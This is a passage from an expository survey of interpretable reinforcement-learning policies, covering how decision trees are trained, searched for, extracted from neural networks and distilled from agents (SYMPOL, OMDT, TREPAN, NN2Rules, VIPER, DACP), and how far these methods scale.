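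A soft tree replaces the jump with a smooth curve, usually the logistic function S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For an obstacle at distance d, the answer "within 30 cm" could have the weight S((30 − d)/5), which is 0.73 at 25 cm and 0.27 at 35 cm. Every state then goes down both branches, and the final decision blends all the leaves. Each test also usually mixes several features. The smooth curve makes a soft tree easy to train, but the blending and mixed features make it hard to read. In 2020, Silva and colleagues proposed hardening the tree after training by keeping only one feature and one sharp threshold at each test.

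But hardening produces a different policy from the one that earned the reward. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) measured the drop in performance in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. On CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, soft trees reached the maximum score of 500, but their hardened versions scored 128. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) also implemented the method but left it out of their analysis because the resulting trees did no better than random actions.

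Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard throughout training. At each test it uses only the feature with the highest weight and rounds the logistic function's output to 0 or 1, so the agent always acts on an ordinary decision tree. SYMPOL ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient. This makes the gradient approximate, but the supervisor reads exactly the tree that the algorithm trained. SYMPOL works inside PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that it can be extended to any gradient-based reinforcement-learning algorithm.

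Training a hard tree is less stable than training a network, because a change to the top test can send many states down different branches. SYMPOL therefore increases the amount of experience it collects between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. During training, a neural network estimates how good each state is, but the finished agent doesn't use it to make decisions.

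The table gives average returns over five training runs with five test episodes each. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Hardened soft tree | Soft tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −205 | −77 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −221 | −124 | 241 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94 | −10 | −4 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,343 | −310 | −191 |

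SYMPOL comes close to the network on three of the five tasks. It clearly fails on LunarLander, where the usual score for solving the task is 200. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees which test one feature at a time may not suit physical relationships. Such trees do better in grid worlds, where the features are categories such as "lava" or "wall". In one grid world, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network scored 0.760.

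SYMPOL's trees have 50.5 nodes on average, counting leaves. The hardened soft trees average 16.5 but perform much worse. Because SYMPOL's trees have a maximum depth of 7, a person can trace any decision through at most seven tests, although learning the whole policy means reading about 50 nodes.

One of these trees revealed a fault that wasn't apparent from the agent's score. In a grid world called DistShift, the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal, both of which had fixed positions during training. SYMPOL solved the task every time. But the researchers saw that its tree never tests for the goal. The agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Agents with neural networks also got stuck, but inspecting their weights would not have revealed the problem beforehand. After the researchers retrained the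 SYMPOL agent with random positions, its new tree tested for the goal and solved the changed versions.

### Searching for the best small tree

Exact search can prove that no better tree of the same size exists, which gradient training can't do. It needs a complete description of the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each transition.

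Vos and Verwer turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method, OMDT, solves

$$\max\sum_{s,a}x_{s,a}\,r_{s,a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a x_{s,a}-\gamma\sum_{s',a}P_{s',s,a}\,x_{s',a}=p_0(s),\qquad x_{s,a}\le\frac{\pi_{s,a}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here x is how often the agent takes action a in state s, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before, and r is the expected reward. The equation requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there, where p₀ and P give the probabilities of starting and arriving. The variable π is 1 if the tree chooses action a in state s and 0 otherwise, so the last constraint rules out every action that the tree doesn't choose. Further constraints, omitted here, give each test one feature and one threshold, and each leaf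 one action.

OMDT's trees, limited to a depth of 3 and so to at most seven tests, came close to the best possible policy in 8 of 13 small environments. In one environment, where a robot navigates a three-dimensional grid, an exact tree copy of an optimal policy needed 68 tests, while OMDT's tree performed equally well with 7. In 7 of the 13 environments, the solver proved within two hours that no better tree exists within this depth limit.

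OMDT's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent has 2,424 states. After two hours, OMDT's tree for this game scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for optimal play, while a tree fitted to an existing policy scored 0.80.

Requiring the best possible performance can also make a tree larger than it needs to be. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot in a slippery maze. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and requires a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, or 4% more. It mostly avoids a staircase-shaped corner of the maze and acts imperfectly inside it.

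The search begins with the best policy of any size. If this policy fits into a tree of the permitted depth, the search ends. If not, the algorithm divides the possible trees into smaller groups and repeats the procedure, discarding any group whose best conceivable policy can't beat the best tree so far. For a model with 1.5 million states, the method cut an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% in performance. A leaf in these trees may name an action that is unavailable in some states, in which case the agent picks an available action at random.

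*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) saves time by alternating between two steps. It estimates how good each state is under the current tree, then finds the best tree for those estimates, giving more weight to states the current tree visits often. The paper reports that this is ten times as fast as earlier methods. Each step has an exact solution, but this does not prove that the final tree is the best overall.

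All three methods need the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, an algorithm has to run each candidate tree in the environment. *In Search of Trees* (2024) estimates that a fixed shape with n tests has on the order of |P|ⁿ·|A|ⁿ⁺¹ candidate trees, where |P| is the number of predicates and |A| the number of actions. Seven tests, 20 predicates and 4 actions give about 84 trillion trees, so the method depends on skipping most of them.

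### Compact forms for verified controllers

Engineers can also compute a controller from a model of a system, with a guarantee that the controller meets a specification. The output is typically a table of the permitted actions in each state, and one traffic controller's table covers 16.6 million states. A decision tree that replaces such a table must permit only actions that the table permits, or the guarantee no longer holds. Tree learning therefore continues until every leaf is exactly right, which can make the tree very large.

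Better predicates can shorten it. For example, one test of whether the braking distance exceeds the gap ahead can replace many separate thresholds for speed and distance. But engineers have to know which combinations of variables are meaningful, just as people had to supply the vocabulary for Hayes and Shah's summaries.

Trees also grow large because the same group of tests has to be repeated wherever it is needed. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, store each group once and let several branches lead to it. Binary decision diagrams have long done this, but they usually break numbers into bits, so even "temperature at most 19" takes at least five tests. A predicate decision diagram keeps the tree's own tests. The method puts these tests in a fixed order, merges identical parts, looks for a better order and removes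 impossible branches, such as one where the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20. Finally, it simplifies the diagram by ignoring what happens in states that are not in the original table.

On average over 25 controllers, the diagrams had 16% fewer tests than the trees. Most of this reduction comes from one controller, which needed 8,648 tests as a tree and 344 as a diagram. Without it, the average reduction is about 4%. Eight diagrams were smaller than the corresponding tree, eight were the same size and nine were larger, because the fixed order can add more tests than merging removes.

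Some agents also need memory. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse in a maze that can detect only which neighbouring cells are open, so different places look the same to it. Its policy has two modes, and it moves left from one type of cell in the first mode but right from the same type in the second. No tree based only on the current observation could do both. Azeem and colleagues give each mode one tree for choosing the action and another for deciding when to switch modes. On one set of benchmarks, the trees for switching were on average 13.5 times smaller than the original tables, and the trees for actions were 1.7 times smaller.

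The researchers then tried to understand the policies themselves. One policy controlled a rover that had to cross a grid without running out of fuel. The rover's decision trees gave clear rules, such as moving south from the starting corner and later east, north and west. But the researchers had to work out that the rover was going in circles, which let it return to its starting corner to refuel until it reached the next station. They conclude that readable rules are not yet an intuitive explanation. Clancey's objection to MYCIN applies here too, although no expert ever had the missing reason in mind.

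### The case for native rules

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument for models that decide by readable rules in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that if an explanation agreed with the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

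Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. For example, a short rule list based on age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate that risk from more than 130 factors. When an agent decides by readable rules, people can also change the agent itself by editing them, as participants did in a study with the cooking game Overcooked.

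Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. A robot with a camera receives pixels, and a predicate such as "pixel 3,041 is brighter than 0.4" is precise but means nothing to a nurse. Raw text poses the same problem. Engineers can train a neural network to recognise people and obstacles, then run a tree on its output. If the network makes a mistake, the tree can show which predicate was wrong, but not why the network made the mistake.

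Performance can suffer even when the features are meaningful. Vos and Verwer's results support Rudin's claim for small environments, but LunarLander is a counterexample, at least for the trees that SYMPOL can find. The acceptable drop in performance depends on its consequences. The maze robot's extra half step is harmless, but a similar percentage drop in the chance of avoiding a collision would not be.

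Native rules can also be unreadable. The largest of Chakraborty and colleagues' diagrams still has 72,192 tests. It reproduces the controller's decisions exactly, and an engineer can trace any single decision through it, but nobody could approve the whole policy by reading it. Where only a neural network performs well enough, the supervisor has to oversee the network, so any rules about its behaviour must be extracted from it.

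## How are rules extracted from a trained neural network?

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function to the next layer. Researchers can extract rules from a trained network by examining these weights or by studying only which outputs the network gives for which inputs.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies extraction methods by this difference. Decompositional methods derive rules for individual units and join them into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two. Researchers still use these terms, as in *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on running networks on small devices. Most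 of the methods were designed for classifiers, which sort cases into categories, but the categories can also be an agent's actions.

### Reading rules from the weights

Suppose one unit in the delivery robot's network has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights are 4 for "person near", 2 for "path blocked" and −3 for "moving slowly". The unit fires, or outputs 1, if the weights of the "yes" inputs add up to more than a threshold of 2.5.

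| Person near | Path blocked | Moving slowly | Total | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | no |
| no | no | yes | −3 | no |
| no | yes | no | 2 | no |
| no | yes | yes | −1 | no |
| yes | no | no | 4 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | no |
| yes | yes | no | 6 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes |

Two rules cover the three combinations that fire it:

- If person near AND path blocked, the unit fires.
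- If person near AND NOT moving slowly, the unit fires.

A program can find these rules without the table by fixing some inputs and assuming the worst case for the others. When a person is near, the worst case is a slow robot on a clear path. The total is then 1, so "person near" is not enough by itself. Adding "path blocked" raises the worst-case total to 3, which is enough.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, call this search SUBSET and explain that it fails for larger units because a unit with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, more than a billion for 30 inputs. Their alternative, published in 1991, looks for rules of the form "at least N of these M conditions are true". It groups inputs with similar weights, replaces each weight with the group's average, and drops groups that can't affect the result.

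In one example, a unit has three inputs with weights of about 6.1, four with weights of about 1.1, and a threshold of 10.9. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy inputs add up to 12.2. The light inputs therefore never matter, and the unit fires when at least two of the three heavy inputs are true.

Towell and Shavlik used the method on a network that recognises promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. It turned about 3,000 connections into a short set of rules, which they admit is somewhat murky. The rules made no more errors on new examples than the network did. But they had built the network from biologists' rules before training it, so each unit started with a known meaning. After training, almost every unit was either fully on or fully off. Ordinary networks have neither property. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that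 these networks usually spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts, so a correct rule about one unit may mean nothing to a reader.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided the problem in 1995 with TREPAN, a pedagogical method that needs only the network's answers. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm divides its training examples at every test, so the lower tests depend on very few of them. In a dataset of 303 heart patients, for instance, four levels of tests leave an average of 19 patients in each branch. TREPAN can generate as many additional patients as it needs, because the network can label any input. It grows a tree as follows:

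1. Replace the correct labels of the training examples with the labels the network gives them.
2. Choose the leaf where a further test could improve fidelity most. Its score is the share of cases that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those that the tree gets wrong. A leaf that 10% of cases reach, half of them wrongly labelled, scores 0.05. It comes before a leaf that 40% reach with one in ten wrong, which scores 0.04.
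3. Generate random inputs that pass every test on the way to this leaf, until there are at least 1,000 cases including the training examples, and have the network label them.
4. Find the single test that best separates the labels, then try to improve it by adding conditions.
5. Close a branch when further generated inputs indicate that nearly all its cases have the same label. Stop when no branches remain open or the tree has 15 tests.

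The fourth step can produce an m-of-n test, which is true when at least m of its n conditions are true. For example, "at least 2 of {person near, path blocked, moving fast}" replaces

(person near AND path blocked) OR (person near AND moving fast) OR (path blocked AND moving fast).

Such tests can each contain several conditions, so counting only the tests makes a tree look smaller than it is. On the heart data, TREPAN's trees had an average of 11.8 tests, compared with 17.5 for C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns from the data directly. But TREPAN's trees had more conditions, with an average of 20.8 compared with 17.5. On a task about DNA that codes for proteins, TREPAN's trees were much smaller by both measures, with 10 tests and 36 conditions compared with 155 of each for C4.5.

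The trees matched the network on new cases 94.1% of the time for heart disease, 95.9% for congressional votes, 92.4% for protein coding and 85.7% for promoters. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so some of the inputs it generates may combine values that never occur together in practice. A tree limited to 15 tests may then waste some of them on such inputs.

Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, asks why anyone should train a tree on the answers of an imperfect network when the original data are available. One reason is accuracy. TREPAN's trees, which were trained on a network's answers, were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference on the promoters task could be due to chance. The more important reason for a supervisor is that a tree trained on the original data describes the data rather than the network that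 makes the decisions.

### Mixed methods

Al Iqbal's own method, HERETIC, runs the training examples through the network and records each unit's inputs and outputs. It then fits a small decision tree to each unit and substitutes the trees into one another until only the original inputs remain. Suppose the robot's output unit has the rule "stop if unit U fires", and U is the unit in the table above. Substitution gives "stop if person near AND (path blocked OR NOT moving slowly)". HERETIC then simplifies the combined formula.

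Al Iqbal calls this eclectic because it examines units but learns their rules from examples. El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify similar methods that build a tree for each unit as decompositional. They do classify DEDEC as eclectic. It uses the weights to rank the inputs before it extracts rules. In practice, a method's requirements matter more than its label. For example, a hospital that buys a robot may be able to test it but not see its weights, in which case it can use only pedagogical methods.

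HERETIC treats every unit as on or off, and this rounding loses information. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) measured the effect in a network that classifies photographs of roads. They rounded the output of each kernel, a group of units that responds to the same visual pattern across the image, and extracted rules about which kernels were active. On new images of three types of scene, the network was 90.2% accurate and the 31 extracted rules were 81.6% accurate. To make the rules readable, the researchers also had to name each kernel by looking at the images that activated it most strongly.

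### A rule list with perfect fidelity

Rounding isn't necessary if the units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common type today. A ReLU outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise, so once a rule has established whether the unit is on, its output is either a known weighted sum or 0.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses this property to convert a whole network into rules. For each unit in the first layer, the method finds the combinations of input values that switch it on or off and stores the weighted sum that applies under each. In the next layer, it combines the stored conditions, discards contradictory combinations such as "red AND yellow", and adds up the corresponding sums. It repeats this until it reaches the output, where it keeps the conditions that lead to a "yes".

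Their example network has two hidden units and judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big):

$$n_1=\max(0,\ 4\,\text{red}+\text{yellow}+\text{small}+2\,\text{medium}+2\,\text{big}-5)$$

$$n_2=\max(0,\ 3\,\text{red}+2\,\text{yellow}+2\,\text{small}+3\,\text{medium}+3\,\text{big}-5)$$

The answer is "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. For a big red tomato, both units output 1, so the answer is "ripe". For a small red tomato or any yellow one, both units output 0. The extracted rules are "if red AND medium, then ripe" and "if red AND big, then ripe".

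With ReLU units, the full list of rules matches the network on every possible input because the method covers all of them without approximation. The inputs must be categories, however, so Lal and Mithal sorted numbers such as age into three ranges before training. The list exactly describes the resulting network, which receives the range each number falls in rather than the number itself.

Full lists can be very long, so Lal and Mithal also tested a shorter version that leaves out the rules no training example satisfied. Any case that matches none of the remaining rules counts as a "no". The shorter list can therefore disagree with the network only by giving "no" where the network gives "yes".

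| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

How quickly fidelity rises with the number of rules depends on the dataset. If one adds the rules in descending order of how many training examples they cover, the first few account for most of the fidelity. For Adult Income, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, 4% of the rules are enough for 99.2% fidelity. For Cars, leaving out just 19 of the 182 rules lowers fidelity by 5.5 percentage points.

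The last column matters most to someone looking for faults. On Nursery and Cars, the shorter list reproduces only about half of the network's mistakes, although the fractions suggest that the network made only about 32 mistakes on Nursery and 13 on Cars. The network is more likely to make mistakes on unusual cases, and the shorter list omits the rules for those cases.

Although these networks had only nine hidden units, the full list of rules for Adult Income is about seven times as long as a list of every different "yes" case in the training data would be. Part of the length is avoidable, because the method always tests features in the same order, which breaks some rules into several narrower ones. In the tomato example, it produced two rules where "red AND NOT small" would do.

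### Turning a network into an exact tree

When the inputs are numbers, an exact conversion produces a tree whose tests are weighted sums. Suppose a robot brakes according to its distance d from an obstacle, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. Its network has two ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, 2v − d) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − d), and the robot brakes if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5. The tree first tests whether each unit is on, then applies the formula that holds in that case:

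```
2v > d?
    yes: d < 1?
             yes: brake if 2v − 2d > −0.5
             no:  brake if 2v − d > 0.5
    no:  d < 1?
             yes: brake if d < 0.5
             no:  do not brake
```

Each of the four branches is a linear region, a set of inputs for which the same units are on and one linear formula gives the output. The tree matches the network exactly, and its first test is easy to interpret because it checks whether the robot would reach the obstacle in less than two seconds. Training doesn't usually produce weights that are this easy to interpret, and with 20 inputs each test may be a sum of 20 terms.

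The number of branches can double with every unit, so 10 hidden units allow up to 1,024 branches and 30 allow more than a billion. Many of these branches are contradictory, so no input can follow them. For example, five units with two inputs correspond to five lines in a plane, which divide it into at most 16 regions, so at least 16 of the 32 possible branches are contradictory. But *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates an earlier proof that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so removing contradictory branches does not always keep the tree small.

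In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) converted networks with 10 hidden units, including some that control a simulated sheepdog, into decision trees. The table shows averages for the sheep-gathering task. C5, an ordinary tree learner that tests one feature at a time, was fitted to the network's answers. Extended C-Net, their eclectic method, fits such a tree to the last hidden layer, then translates its tests back into weighted sums of the inputs.

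| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tree | 232 | 9.0 | 100% |
| C5 | 791 | 5.0 | 94.16% |
| Extended C-Net | 137 | 3.7 | 99.45% |

The exact tree is more faithful to the network than C5's tree and has fewer rules, but each rule is harder to read because its conditions combine several inputs. The fidelity scores come from tests on random states, which may differ from those the sheepdog meets.

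Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, make the conversion faster and extend it to networks that process images and sequences, although they still expect problems scaling it to images. They acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand. Instead of showing users the tree or its rules, they use it to calculate how much each input contributes to the output, and give users a list of the important inputs. Engineers can also use these calculations as a reference for checking other explanation methods.

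A supervisor who wants to check one rule may not need the whole tree. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a statement about a network that either holds for every input or fails for at least one. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe an early method, by the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun, for checking whether a rule holds. It takes the range of inputs that the rule covers and calculates, layer by layer, which outputs are possible. If "stop" is the only possible output for "person near", the rule has no exceptions, however many regions the network has.

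### How far extraction has scaled

El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers with 81 methods, the first from 1988. Most of the methods were for networks with no more than three hidden layers. Besides fidelity, accuracy and size, they list two measures of quality. Consistency is whether the rules still give the same predictions after the network is retrained, and completeness is the share of cases that the rules cover. None of these measures requires a person to read the rules. They also find that researchers have neglected the removal of redundant rules. The review leaves out reinforcement learning, recurrent networks (which process sequences) and convolutional networks (which process images).

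Recent work on whole networks still often uses small ones. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts logic programs from networks with 32 to 128 hidden units. In the best case, the network was 96.3% accurate and the extracted rules were 94% accurate, so the two disagree on at least 2.3% of cases.

*NeuroRule* (2026) searches for rules by simulated evolution, using the network's answers as targets. On three sets of clinical data, the rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on familiar kinds of cases but more accurate on unfamiliar ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the rules capture the data's underlying principles. The rules might therefore be a good replacement for the network, but as an explanation of it, they hide some of its mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

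*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that rules extracted after training never match the network exactly, and proposes networks that people can read directly as logical formulas. Methods that round or sample do have this flaw, but NN2Rules and the exact trees match the network exactly. Their problem is the length of their output, and a network designed as a formula could also be too long to read easily.

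For language models, researchers have so far extracted rules about parts of the network. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies the layers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, that combine information from different words. Its rules describe features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something in the text. One feature becomes active when the word "then" follows an earlier "If". About 100 rules of this kind describe most features well, but the fit is worse in later layers. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer also have rules in which an earlier word suppresses the feature, and these are easy to miss when looking only at examples that activate it. All these rules predict whether a feature is active, but a supervisor would still need to know how thousands of features together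 produce the model's next word.

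## How is a learned policy turned into a decision tree?

A policy is harder to copy than a classifier because the copy's own mistakes change which states it reaches next. Suppose the delivery robot's network also steers, and engineers fit a tree to a log of its driving. The network keeps to the middle of the corridor, so the log has no states in which the robot is close to a wall. When the tree takes control, a slight steering error brings the robot nearer to a wall. The tree was fitted without examples from there, so its next action may also be wrong and take the robot further from the states in the log.

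*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on the mistakes that a copy of a policy can make. If the copy chooses the wrong action in a share ε of the states that the original visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average in a run of T steps. At each step, it has a chance of about ε of leaving familiar states, and after that it may get all the remaining steps wrong. For a copy with a fidelity of 99.99% and a run of 1,000 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes per run on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later states.

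### Dataset aggregation

Copying from a fixed log is known as behavioural cloning. Ross and colleagues' alternative is dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as behavioural cloning with an added loop for collecting data. For a tree, it works as follows:

1. Let the original act, and record each state and action.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
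3. Let the tree act. Record the states it reaches, but label each one with the action the original would have taken there.
4. Add these states to the earlier data and fit a new tree to all of it.
5. Repeat the last two steps, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

The third step adds examples of how to recover, which the robot's log lacked. When the tree lets the robot drift towards the wall, the network labels that state "steer back", and the next tree learns from that example. Early trees may visit many states that a better tree would never reach, so the original network can choose some of the actions in the first few rounds.

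Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, the total reward of one of the copies falls short of the original's by at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best available copy on all the states collected, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the original takes over afterwards. If the original can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. But if one mistake can ruin the whole run, as when a balancing pole falls over, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

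The method needs an original policy that can label any state on request, which is easy for a network but tedious for a human driver. It also needs a tree that can represent that policy reasonably well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, a 2021 paper on learning tree policies, points out that a tree that approximates the original poorly also performs poorly. Repeating the loop doesn't solve this problem.

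### VIPER

DAgger treats every disagreement with the original policy as equally bad. To estimate how bad each mistake is, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the reward estimates that many networks also provide. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and the original policy chooses every action after that. The state's value, V(s), is the total reward to expect if the original policy chooses the first action as well.

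Their algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger but changes how it fits the tree:

1. Let the network act in the first round and the latest tree in later rounds. The network labels every state.
2. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the loss from taking the worst possible action there.

4. Draw a new training set from the data, choosing states with a probability proportional to their weight.
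5. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.
6. After the last round, return the tree that performs best in validation.

Suppose the delivery robot's data from a night shift contain 1,000 states. Near a person, the best action is worth 10 and the worst −50, so the weight is 60. In a clear corridor, where stopping only wastes a little time, the values are 10 and 9, so the weight is 1. A blocked path with nobody near has a weight of 3.

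| Situation | States | Weight | Share of data | Share of new training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person near | 20 | 60 | 2% | 50% |
| Path blocked, no one near | 100 | 3 | 10% | 13% |
| Clear corridor | 880 | 1 | 88% | 37% |

Suppose the tree may have only one test. Without weights, the best test is "path blocked?", which gives the poor surrogate from earlier that waits if the path is blocked and otherwise moves. It is wrong only in the 20 states with a person near, so its fidelity is 98%. With weights, those 20 errors count as 1,200, and the better test is "person near?", which gives a tree that stops if a person is near and otherwise moves. This tree is wrong in the 100 states with a blocked path, so its fidelity is 90%, but those errors count as only 300.

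The weight depends on the worst action, even if the tree is unlikely to choose it. Near a person, waiting may be as safe as stopping, but VIPER gives the state a weight of 60 because moving would be a disaster. The tree may therefore use some of its tests to separate two harmless actions. When a reinforcement-learning method provides no Q-values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action, so the weights no longer measure lost reward directly.

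Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which the copy with higher fidelity earns less reward. An agent moves along a row of squares. The best policy is to go left and turn down at one square to reach a large reward. A copy that always goes left agrees with this policy everywhere on its route except at that square, so it misses the turn and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but it reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

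They also prove a better guarantee than DAgger's for a version of their method, without the separate factor u. But the proof requires a convex error measure, which decision trees don't have, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic that has to be justified by experiments.

### VIPER's results

The table compares VIPER's trees with the networks they copy. A tree's nodes include both its tests and its leaves.

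| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated runner) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the maximum possible. In Atari Pong, the tree receives numbers such as the position and speed of the ball, not pixels.

DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20 out of 21, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. VIPER's tree for a perfect score was therefore six times as large as its tree for 20 points. A supervisor who wants to read the policy might prefer the smaller tree despite the lost point, although even 127 nodes are a lot to read.

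Bastani and colleagues mainly aimed to produce policies that a computer could check, and they report no fidelity scores for VIPER. Vos and Verwer show that VIPER's trees are not always the best of their size. Later work, such as *MAVIPER* (2022), extends the method to teams of agents.

### What can be proved about a tree

A tree is easier to check than a network because it divides the possible states into regions with simple boundaries and a fixed action in each. In the simplified Pong game, a ball bounces around a box and the player must use a paddle to keep it from hitting the floor. The ball's motion between bounces also follows simple linear formulas, so Bastani and colleagues could write the game and the tree as one large logical formula.

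The tree never loses if a ball that starts in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again from its new position. The check used Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, to look for a starting state from which the ball doesn't return within 40 steps. If no such state exists, the tree never loses.

Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Testing had not revealed this problem, because the tree had a perfect average score over 50 test games. Adding a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the problematic region fixed it, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. In both cases, Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

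The proofs for cart-pole are more limited. One shows that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles at its target. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, even though both earned the maximum return, so the researchers had to copy a controller designed with a mathematical model of the system instead. The resulting tree has a single test, with a linear formula in each leaf. They proved it stable for a small range of starting states, again with approximate physics.

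For Atari Pong, the researchers had no model of the game's physics, so they could check only robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the action changes. For a tree, this means finding the nearest state that reaches a leaf with a different action. The calculation took less than three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a tool for checking networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It checked a separately trained network, and its answers were less precise.

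### Pruning a distilled tree

If a tree is too large to read, engineers can remove parts of it and measure how much worse the tree gets. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Mark Ringer and Michel Tokic start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, fitted to the actions of trained networks. They compare three ways to shrink these trees, including limiting the depth and removing tests where nearly all the training examples already have the same action.

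The third method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), also uses the tree's performance:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree. If its return is still high enough, keep the change. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
4. Merge any two neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which doesn't change the policy.
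5. Repeat until no further removal is acceptable.

The return required of each smaller tree depends on the largest loss allowed per step and the minimum return allowed overall. Suppose the original tree's return is 200, each step may lose up to 10, and the minimum is 160. The first smaller tree's return must be at least 190. If it is 192, the next tree's return must be at least 182, and so on down to 160.

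Ringer and Tokic tested ten tasks. Before pruning, most of the trees performed about as well as their networks. On Swimmer, for example, both scored 355. But on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917, and on HalfCheetah the scores were 5,023 and 8,898. The researchers attribute these gaps to the limit on the number of leaves. The training data may also have contributed, since it came from running the networks rather than the trees.

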